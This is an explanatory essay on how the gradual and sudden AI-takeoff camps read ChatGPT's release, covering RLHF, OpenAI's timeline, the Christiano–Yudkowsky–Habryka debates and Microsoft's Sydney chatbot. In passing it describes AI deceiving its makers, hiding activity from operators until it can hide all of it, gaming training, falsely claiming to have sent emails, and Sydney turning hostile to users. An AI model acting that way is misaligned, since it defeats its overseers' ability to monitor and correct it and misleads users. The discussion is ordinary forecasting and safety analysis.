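# How the gradual and sudden takeoff camps read the release of ChatGPT

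## The release of ChatGPT and the dispute over AI takeoff

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an American AI company, released to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Users type questions or requests in ordinary language, and it replies in kind. It can explain things, draft text, correct code and answer follow-up questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 100 million users within two months, which puts it among the fastest-adopted software products ever.

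For people who study the long-run course of AI, the release also became evidence in an older argument about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. They disagree over whether it will be gradual or sudden. ChatGPT was well short of takeoff, but it mattered to the argument because both sides had made claims about how AI would progress before then, and its abilities seemed to most people to have appeared suddenly. Gradualists held that AI's abilities had been rising steadily and that only public attention had jumped. Others thought a small change had suddenly made existing but unused abilities available, and a third group thought the release was little evidence about takeoff either way. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what OpenAI had changed and when.

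### From text prediction to a chat assistant

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) that such a model generates text that looks like random web pages and can take on almost any persona found there. It does not answer questions by default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported a sample in which GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, since a line like the original request could easily come from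 a list of exercises. Skilled users got around the problem with a "few-shot" prompt, which puts several worked examples before the question so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation.

Instruction tuning removes the need for the trick by training a base model further so that it answers requests instead of continuing them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

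1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own invention. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. With the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
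3. The tuned model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO nudged the language model towards answers with higher scores.

The reward model assigns a score, *r(x, y)*, to answer *y* to prompt *x*. When a contractor prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, training pushes σ(*r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)*) towards 1. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the expression serves as the predicted probability that a person prefers *a*. Learning a score from rankings and then optimising against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score only approximates human judgement, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The final step therefore includes a penalty that discourages the language model from moving far from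 its starting point to raise its score.

All this took far less computation than the original training. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them. For the largest InstructGPT, the demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. OpenAI suggested, as one way of thinking about it, that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because so little extra training could not teach much that was new. The inference is reasonable, though the share of computation measures only indirectly how much a model has learned. Schulman gave Patel a more direct example. Early versions of ChatGPT produced false claims of having sent an email or called a car. Roughly 30 examples explaining that the model couldn't do such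 things were enough to correct the problem, including for abilities the examples never mentioned.

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a newer base model in a series it named GPT-3.5. According to the launch post by OpenAI (2022), the company used the same methods as for InstructGPT but changed the data. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. To collect rankings, it selected messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, sampled alternatives to each message and had the trainers rank them.

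The conversational format changed the model's behavior as well as its interface. According to Schulman, "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a badly defined task, both for the model and for the person writing the training examples. He says people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so their examples were more consistent and so was the resulting model. OpenAI showed the difference with a trick question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened and described how excited Columbus had been. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

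### What OpenAI built and when it released it

The order of events matters for every later argument because models finished training well before outsiders first used them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters |
| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT goes live on OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers use its models |
| Early 2022 | The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finishes training |
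| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI announces InstructGPT as the default on its API |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
| Shortly before ChatGPT | OpenAI releases an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 to the public |

The InstructGPT dates come from OpenAI's January 2022 announcement. The early 2022 date for GPT-3.5 comes from both OpenAI's launch post and Schulman. Schulman also told Patel about the August 2022 date and the instruction model that came out "a little before ChatGPT". He did not name the model, but it was almost certainly text-davinci-003, the latest of the three GPT-3.5 models in OpenAI's index, as quoted in Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*

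The InstructGPT models that became the default in January 2022 used the same human feedback data as the models in Ouyang and colleagues' research paper, but a slightly different training method. Customers had instruction-following models for well over a year before ChatGPT, though not necessarily ones trained exactly as the paper described.

GPT-3.5 had existed for most of a year when the public first used it through ChatGPT. Schulman's team had spent most of that time on the chat assistant and had let friends and family try it. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, a stronger model, three months before the launch. Schulman recalled that its first instruction-tuned versions sometimes gave amazing outputs but also made things up and were clearly not ready for release. Outsiders had little way of knowing any of this. AIwire (2022) reported in the week after the launch that OpenAI had not previously announced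 even GPT-3.5.

### Fast is one question, continuous is another

Writers on takeoff have measured its speed in different ways. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used clock time. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

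In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) measured takeoff by economic growth instead. Paul Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and is a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander (2022) in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval beyond anything in living memory, and on Bostrom's clock it might well count as moderate. Christiano's pattern, in which a slower doubling comes before one four times as fast, can still fail, though it rarely has. AI Impacts found exceptions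 only between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, at some point in the six millennia before that.

Because "slow" is misleading, many writers now ask whether takeoff will be continuous. Gradualists expect slightly weaker systems that already change the world to come before each highly capable one. Those who expect a discontinuity think ability will at some point leap well beyond what earlier trends and products suggested. Neither view implies a particular speed. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was discussing, expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. That takeoff would be continuous but very fast. A sudden leap to somewhat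 above human level, followed by decades of little change, would be discontinuous but slow by Bostrom's measure.

Whether the distinction matters in practice is disputed. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) contrasts a true step with a curve so steep that it looks like one from a distance. The steep curve includes intermediate systems, such as an AI that has begun to deceive its makers but is still bad at it, and people can study those systems or stop before the next one. One reader objected that if an AI went from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, the continuity of its progress would help nobody. Kulveit replied that developers could still halt the training partway, and that something able to learn so fast would probably have had weaker forerunners. His answer assumes that someone is watching closely and is willing to stop, which depends more on institutions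 than on the shape of the curve.

How sudden progress looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit notes that DeepMind's Go-playing programs look much less like a jump when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against calendar time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities spread through the economy. Capabilities could improve quickly inside a laboratory while the world outside stayed the same, or a modest improvement could reach everyone at once. ChatGPT's user numbers mainly reflect diffusion.

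### Why Christiano expects smooth progress and Yudkowsky a break

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an excellent version of something, someone can usually build a slightly worse version that is already valuable. Since AI companies want useful products, they should find the easy improvements early and leave few large gains undiscovered. Much of his case depends on this competition premise. Alexander illustrates it with a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales explode when it remembers, but a company that cared about profit would not have forgotten for so long. Human evolution is the most difficult precedent for Christiano's view, because humans have far more technological power than chimpanzees despite a fairly small difference in brains. He replies that natural selection was not optimizing for technological ability, so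 that potential could go unused, whereas AI developers are trying to build something useful. He also expects mediocre self-improving AI to come before great self-improving AI and to speed up research in the meantime. He holds these views with moderate confidence, and Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of sudden takeoff since the 2000s, grants that precursors will exist but denies that their impact must be proportional to their similarity to the final system. In the 2021 exchange published as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, he pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He also asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of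 its transactions. Some properties have thresholds, so an AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to do nothing until it can hide all of it. He also reads the evolutionary record differently from Christiano. If a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced creatures able to master nuclear physics, then some small change in design brings a large gain in generality, whatever traits natural selection favored. An AI able to redesign itself might make such changes faster than anyone could follow. Meanwhile, slow regulators could keep weaker systems from ever having much effect on economic output.

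Christiano and Yudkowsky would both accept that someone can draw a smooth curve through the history afterwards. They disagree about whether that curve will measure something that matters to people at the time. In his reply on evolution, Christiano explains why chimpanzees are a poor guide to a competitive industry, but he does not show that intelligence lacks thresholds. Yudkowsky's examples show only that some technologies have thresholds. A case from the AI industry, with known dates and costs, was therefore more useful to the argument than another analogy.

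### Measured, usable and perceived ability

Any claim about whether ChatGPT was a jump needs to specify which of three quantities it concerns. Measured ability is how well a model scores on tests when someone prompts it competently. Usable ability is what an untrained person can get out of the model through the available product. Perceived ability is what the public, investors or experts believe the models can do.

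Suppose a company has a language model that can help with tax returns, and there is a test of 100 tax questions. An expert in prompting asks the company's best model the questions. Ordinary taxpayers ask the same questions using whatever product they can get. A pollster asks members of the public how many of the questions they think an AI would answer correctly. The numbers in this example are invented.

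| Month | What happens | Measured | Usable | Perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Only a base model exists | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| March | The company tunes the model to follow requests | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| May | A free version appears and the newspapers notice | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| July | The company trains a better model and keeps it in-house | 85 | 60 | 80 |

In January there is an overhang, meaning ability that exists but that people do not yet use or notice. The model can answer 70 questions, but taxpayers get only 20 answers from it. The March tuning is an unlock, a change that takes comparatively few resources and makes existing ability usable. Someone who follows only the news sees a leap in May, although the technology did not change that month, and misses the change in July. GPT-4 is a clear counterpart to the July row, because OpenAI had finished it by August 2022 but at first kept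 it internal.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers from the largest InstructGPT model with answers from GPT-3 of the same size. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it. A skilled user could therefore already have gotten part, but not all, of InstructGPT's advantage from GPT-3. Although people preferred InstructGPT's answers, RLHF at first made the model slightly worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original text prediction back into the training.

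The relevant column depends on the claim being tested. Christiano's argument is about usefulness, which companies compete to improve. A jump in usable ability that rivals could easily have brought about years earlier would count against his view, even if the measured column showed smooth progress. A jump in the perceived column alone would not weaken it.

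## The gradualist reading: ability grew steadily and attention caught up

Christiano gave his reading of ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after the launch, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The post defends his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, when he helped turn RLHF into a practical way of training language models. Some people in AI safety thought this work had done more harm than good, because RLHF makes AI more useful, which attracts money and brings dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, one of these critics, wrote in the comments that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3.

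Christiano disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because of "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality". He expected something to close that gap sooner or later, and if ChatGPT had not done it, he thought the release of GPT-4 probably would have.

### Three causes of the surprise

Christiano listed three things that mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users, whereas it had intended the earlier models for developers. It had also made the chatbot much easier for ordinary people to access. And people had not appreciated the progress since GPT-3, "or even how good GPT-3 was". The first two made ChatGPT spread, and the third is why it astonished the people it reached.

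This is more careful than saying that only attention jumped, because it also includes gains in ability. Christiano counts conversational training and public release as causes, and both raise usable ability. He also told Habryka that capabilities had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On this account, the public saw more than two years of improvements for the first time in a single week and mistook them for one invention.

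Christiano plays down the contribution of RLHF itself. OpenAI had tuned one GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate good answers, and had used reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. He had seen comparisons that suggested "real but modest" effects. He guessed that a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have made much the same impression on the public.

Another reader doubted that a convenient chat window could explain the excitement. This reader had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly felt that it was better at dialogue. This is one person's impression, and the reader admitted they might have prompted the older model badly. It is also evidence only against the idea that the chat window alone explains the excitement. Christiano's list includes training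 for conversation, which could produce this difference.

If Christiano is right about GPT-4, ChatGPT brought the public's awakening forward by less than four months, since OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. But his claim assumes that GPT-4 would have arrived in a product ordinary people could use. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since the middle of 2020, and that hadn't closed the gap between ability and public attention. A stronger model behind the same developer interface might also have gone unnoticed, at least for a while. A consumer release was likely, since Schulman's team had been building a chat assistant for most of 2022, but the date of the awakening would still have depended on a product decision as well as on the model's ability.

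Christiano also estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano attributed the gap to a persistent difference in temperament, since he tends to think that fundamentals drive a technology, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and single events. Someone who starts from fundamentals is likely to see the launch as the moment when people found out about progress that had already happened.

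### Why holding back usability makes the correction larger

Christiano's critics would have preferred safety researchers to leave RLHF alone. He replied that this would create an overhang.

Suppose safety-minded researchers refuse to make language models easier to use. Other people keep building larger ones, so the underlying ability keeps rising. Most people judge AI by what they can get out of it, so their opinion hardly changes while the models stay awkward to use. This slows progress for a time, because investors and engineers avoid a technology they think little of. Then something, perhaps a much stronger model or a competitor's product, reveals how good the models have become. Within weeks, people revise their opinion to account for years of progress. Money and talent arrive together, at a time when the systems are more powerful than they would have been after an earlier correction.

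If ability rises steadily and public opinion stays where the last convincing demonstration left it, the surprise at the next demonstration is proportional to the time between them. Say ability rises by two points a month. A demonstration every three months produces surprises of six points each, while a single demonstration after 30 months, roughly the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, produces one surprise of 60. The points are invented, but at any steady rate the total adjustment over the period is the same whether it comes in small steps or all at once.

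Christiano makes a parallel argument about spending. He would much rather the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If they cost $1 billion, companies that have just learned what such systems can do could quickly afford to train ones ten times as expensive, but if they cost $10 billion, companies would have less room to increase spending suddenly.

He also thinks that most of the effective safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those will show realistic deception and gaming of the training process. A month gained early is therefore worth less than a month lost near the end. He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

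Christiano's argument is weakest where it assumes that ability keeps climbing at close to its old speed while few people are watching. The argument also says that low expectations slow progress for a while, and if they slow it a great deal, *g* falls and the overhang never grows very large. OpenAI had finished training both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before the public took much notice, which gives him some support, but we can't tell from this how much faster the work would have gone with the public's attention and money.

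Christiano used the overhang argument to defend research that makes models usable, not the launch of ChatGPT. In the same exchange, he allowed that one could reasonably think releasing ChatGPT "was a really destructive decision by OpenAI". In a footnote added much later, he wrote that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm, and was plausibly a benefit, because people were doing so little work each week in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI.

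### What ChatGPT's makers said about it

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an *MIT Technology Review* article, four of the people who worked on ChatGPT described it in similar terms. Schulman said the models' raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially", though ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors. Developers had been able to use "the same basic models" through the company's API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the team had not wanted to oversell it "as a big fundamental advance".

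If ability had leapt during the last months of work, the people testing the model should have been the first to notice, and the leap would have startled them before the launch. Instead, the reception startled them. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not mainstream popularity, and Leike admitted that the team did not understand what was making it spread. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that people inside OpenAI work with the models so much that they forget how surprising outsiders can find them.

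The interviews don't support the stronger claim that nothing had improved. Leike's phrase "the same basic models" referred to the models underlying the chatbot, and developers could not use the finished chatbot during that year. Fedus said the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Leike described the model's greater helpfulness as amazing progress and thought this was what people were noticing. OpenAI also had a reason to stress continuity, because it had prepared for the release much as it had for earlier ones. Agarwal explained that the team did not see ChatGPT as "a completely new risk" because GPT-3.5 was already in use.

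Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was puzzled too. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (recorded January 2023), he said the model had been in the API for about ten months and he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot on it. He thought the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT "should have been predictable" and wanted to work out why he had misjudged the reaction. According to Tech Monitor, he had expected about a tenth of the hype and users it got.

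His puzzlement supports the gradualist reading in that it suggests the model held few surprises for those who knew its predecessors. But it also counts against that reading, since people who knew almost exactly what the models could do were unable to forecast when the public would notice. Two years later, Altman (2025) recalled in *Reflections* that OpenAI had always known, in the abstract, that a tipping point would come, but he was still surprised that it turned out to be ChatGPT.

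### From a reading to a release policy

If longer waits between releases cause larger shocks, a developer can soften them by releasing often, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, "is better than a sudden one". People and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI would also learn from each system before building the next, which it considered important because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. Above all, it wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

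Altman said in *The Atlantic* later in 2023, in a passage that The Servitor reproduces, that OpenAI could have kept building in private for five more years and then shown the world "something jaw-dropping", but the public could not have prepared for the shock waves. In 2024, Patel asked Schulman what AI companies would do if AGI came much sooner than expected. Schulman thought they might have to agree to limit training or deployment, but he hoped to avoid a world in which everyone had to coordinate and lock things down, because that would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". He preferred that developers keep releasing systems slightly better than the last, with safety improving in step with ability, and slow down if something began to look scary.

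By March 2024, OpenAI's policy of releasing models gradually had been running for more than a year, and Altman was not sure it was working. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Sam Altman*, that progress felt "pretty continuous" to him. Fridman replied that it looked like a series of leaps from outside. Altman took this as a criticism of OpenAI's strategy. He said that "AI and surprise don't go together" and that the company wanted to avoid "shock updates to the world". If people like Fridman still felt leaps, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release its models in smaller steps.

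*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, adopts the gradualist reading. It says that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasons that developers facing a discontinuity can only rehearse for the decisive moment and treat weak systems with great caution, whereas continuous progress lets them make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. It called the launch of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn, while people who expected a discontinuity saw a setback for safety.

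OpenAI cited GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as an example of the older caution because it had at first withheld the model for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). An earlier version of the passage, which TheZvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the old caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The later version calls it "outsized" and says that OpenAI "initially" held GPT-2 back. The word "initially" makes the example less clear-cut, because a developer who withholds a model and later releases it is also proceeding in steps.

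Frequent release doesn't follow from continuity as automatically as OpenAI makes it sound. Someone can believe that ability rises smoothly and still think a particular release was a mistake, as Christiano's remark about the launch shows. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of OpenAI's 2023 plan, argued that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between AI companies, leaving less time before dangerous systems arrive and making cooperation harder in that time. In the calculation above, a release can shorten *T* and raise *g* at once, and the surprises shrink only if shortening *T* has the larger effect. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that the rise in *g* was small. Habryka's estimate, though still a matter of months, implies a rise several times larger.

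The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that commercial motives also fit the policy rather well. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison quotes from later court evidence, Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He said this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email concerned a different model, and companies often have several motives, but it is still a reason to base the case for steady progress more on dates and test results than on OpenAI's descriptions of itself.

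### How much warning survives when people notice late

Much of the appeal of gradual progress is that it gives people warning. But by gradualists' own account, ability rose for more than two years before ChatGPT's release, partly in public view, and most people didn't notice. If that can happen once, continuous progress may offer less protection than it seems to.

How much of the benefit of gradual progress is lost depends on who needs the warning. Researchers keep almost all of it, because they can follow measured ability whatever the public believes and study each system for faults before building a stronger one. But the "people, policymakers, and institutions" whom OpenAI wants to give time to adapt act on perceived ability. If their perception stays flat and then jumps, steady progress in actual ability does little to help them.

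The loss could be serious in a fast takeoff. In Davidson's three-year takeoff, which starts when AI can do a fifth of human jobs, governments that noticed the start 30 months late would have six months left.

A gradualist can fairly answer that the comparison is too harsh. GPT-3 was easy to ignore because it changed very few people's lives. AI that could do a fifth of all jobs would be much harder to overlook, and so would an economy growing at 19% a year, the rate in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The lag should shrink as the effects grow. But this reply depends on companies putting the systems to work. Yudkowsky argues that regulation could keep weaker systems from having much economic effect, and people would then have little to notice.

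Gradualists can also point out that the jump in attention came while AI could not yet do people much harm. Some of the first public worries concerned homework, and New York's public schools restricted access to ChatGPT. Altman told StrictlyVC that the chatbot was "a very weak and imperfect system", and that it was better for society to start adjusting while the stakes were low. He added that Covid had shown him that society could adapt to massive changes faster than he would have thought. On this view, people noticed AI's progress late, but the sudden awakening in 2022 avoided a worse one later.

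I think this is the better of the two replies, but it works only if perception then keeps up with ability, and OpenAI's own account suggests that perception has not kept up.

By the start of 2025 more than 300 million people were using OpenAI's products every week. Yet that November, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do was "immense". The claim is plausible, though OpenAI cited no survey and has an interest in telling customers they could use more AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes learns very little about how well it does mathematics, however often the company updates it.

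Releases can also fall behind what developers have in-house. In the same January 2023 interview in which he praised gradual release, Altman said OpenAI would "sit on" its technology for much longer than people would like. By then, GPT-4 had been finished for about five months. According to the 2025 safety post, OpenAI may hold back more if a model's risks become unacceptable, either by limiting the model to trusted users or by releasing tools it has developed but not the model itself. Such restrictions may well be wise, but they would leave the public with the least direct experience of the most powerful systems.

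The faster ability grows, the larger the surprise a given delay produces. OpenAI predicted in its 2023 plan that even a transition that began slowly would probably speed up near the end. If *g* rises from two points a month to ten, a six-month delay produces a surprise of 60 points instead of 12. To keep the surprises the same size, developers would have to release five times as often, and people would have to absorb each release five times as fast.

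By 2026 some people who had favored frequent releases were asking for ways to control the speed of progress. In a blog post on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Like iterative deployment, the proposal has AI advance in small steps, but it no longer relies on the technology to develop that way by itself. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, had already asked the US government to support an international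 effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The employees saw a real risk that progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Schulman, who two years earlier had hoped that nobody would need to coordinate a slowdown, is named on the statement.

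## The sudden-change reading: a small addition released existing ability

Limits on how quickly companies build stronger models would offer less protection if existing models could still improve a lot. ChatGPT gives some reason to think such gains are possible.

1. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5, the expensive part of the work, months before the public first used it. This is an observation, and OpenAI's own dates support it.
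2. Further training that took little computation made the model far more useful to ordinary people. The low cost is an observation, at least for InstructGPT. People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's usefulness came from that training.
3. Few people foresaw the effect. This is also an observation. OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison quotes. It had a million users within five days.
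4. Stronger models may therefore hold ability that another cheap step will release just as unexpectedly. This is an extrapolation from one chatbot to systems far beyond it.

The extrapolation also goes from a surprise about demand to a surprise about ability, since OpenAI's staff misjudged how many people would want the chatbot, and the worry is that people will misjudge what stronger models can do.

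Different people have defended different parts of this argument. Habryka argued that RLHF made the difference to ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicted that similar steps would transform later models. The AI researcher Leo Gao explained how steady inputs can produce sudden results. None of them argues from ChatGPT to a sudden takeoff, so the full argument is a reconstruction and not the position of an established camp.

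### Habryka's case for RLHF

In his exchange with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He thought language models already had valuable abilities that companies struggled to turn into products, and that RLHF had removed this "commercialization bottleneck". In his view, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was controlling what they said, including stopping them from saying controversial things. He doubted that training on example dialogues alone would have given OpenAI the same control.

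Christiano thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. This is a serious objection, because Habryka was comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3, and the difference between them reflects two years of improvements to the underlying model as well as the effect of RLHF. Even Aschenbrenner, who gives RLHF a great deal of credit, warns readers not to confuse "clunky old GPT-3" with the "dramatically-improved GPT-3.5" they might know from ChatGPT.

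Habryka had a stronger argument about the competition premise. He said he had spent two years telling people that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He said he might be misremembering, but he recalled that Christiano had doubted this, mainly because more companies would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable. Habryka pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process by the time ChatGPT appeared, except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that somebody was definitely going to use RLHF eventually, and that if nobody had, it would probably have been because cruder methods worked just as well. How much the other labs' delay counts against Christiano depends on whether they overlooked RLHF or had reasons not to pursue it.

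Habryka also estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities research as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He argued that if every important event in AI got that much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the variation in investment there was to explain.

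Habryka answered with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation was due to the success of particular products. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation, and $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that amount. Christiano had been thinking of a narrower definition of AI investment, and said he would probably agree to an increase of 2% to 5% on Habryka's broad one.

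He then corrected his own objection in Habryka's favor. The combined standard deviation of similar independent effects grows only with the square root of their number, because their variances add. If 100 independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. Many separate events could therefore have effects of that size without implying absurd swings in the total.

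The $10 billion figure is therefore still usable as a rough guess, but it measures how investors and rivals reacted rather than how much the model improved. A jump in perceived ability alone could have produced the same reaction. When Habryka learned that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, although the number of users was not evidence of how much RLHF had contributed.

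### Sydney as a comparison case

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it could become hostile or tell users it loved them. It sometimes called itself Sydney, which was an internal code name the model had learned during training, according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*.

Habryka later rejoined the exchange, citing Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as new evidence. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft, in a hurry to launch, had tuned a powerful OpenAI model on sample dialogues and skipped RLHF. If so, Sydney was the result of the next best method, and Habryka considered it "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. He offered to bet that if Microsoft instead tried more supervised training on example answers, the chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

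Gwern was right about the underlying model. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it. The evidence about the training is less direct:

- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the model, described fine-tuning it with OpenAI and testing it in thousands of simulated conversations. She did not mention RLHF.
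- On 1 March, after the trouble had begun, the Bing executive Mikhail Parakhin said that the chatbot's new conversation modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that RLHF was new to the product.
- The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a version of GPT-4 that had not had more training.
- Charles Duhigg wrote in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. His account leaves it unclear whether they did so before the launch or only afterwards.

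Sydney probably had little or no RLHF when it launched, but Microsoft confirmed only which model it used, not how it trained the model.

Even if Gwern's guess was correct, Sydney is a poor experiment, because it differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. It could search the web, so it could find text that users had planted and news stories about its own strange behavior. Parakhin said that in long conversations it lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of replying. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit the length of conversations. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot, which also lacked RLHF, did not. That suggests Microsoft had used poor training data. Habryka thought this "pretty plausible", though he remained somewhat skeptical.

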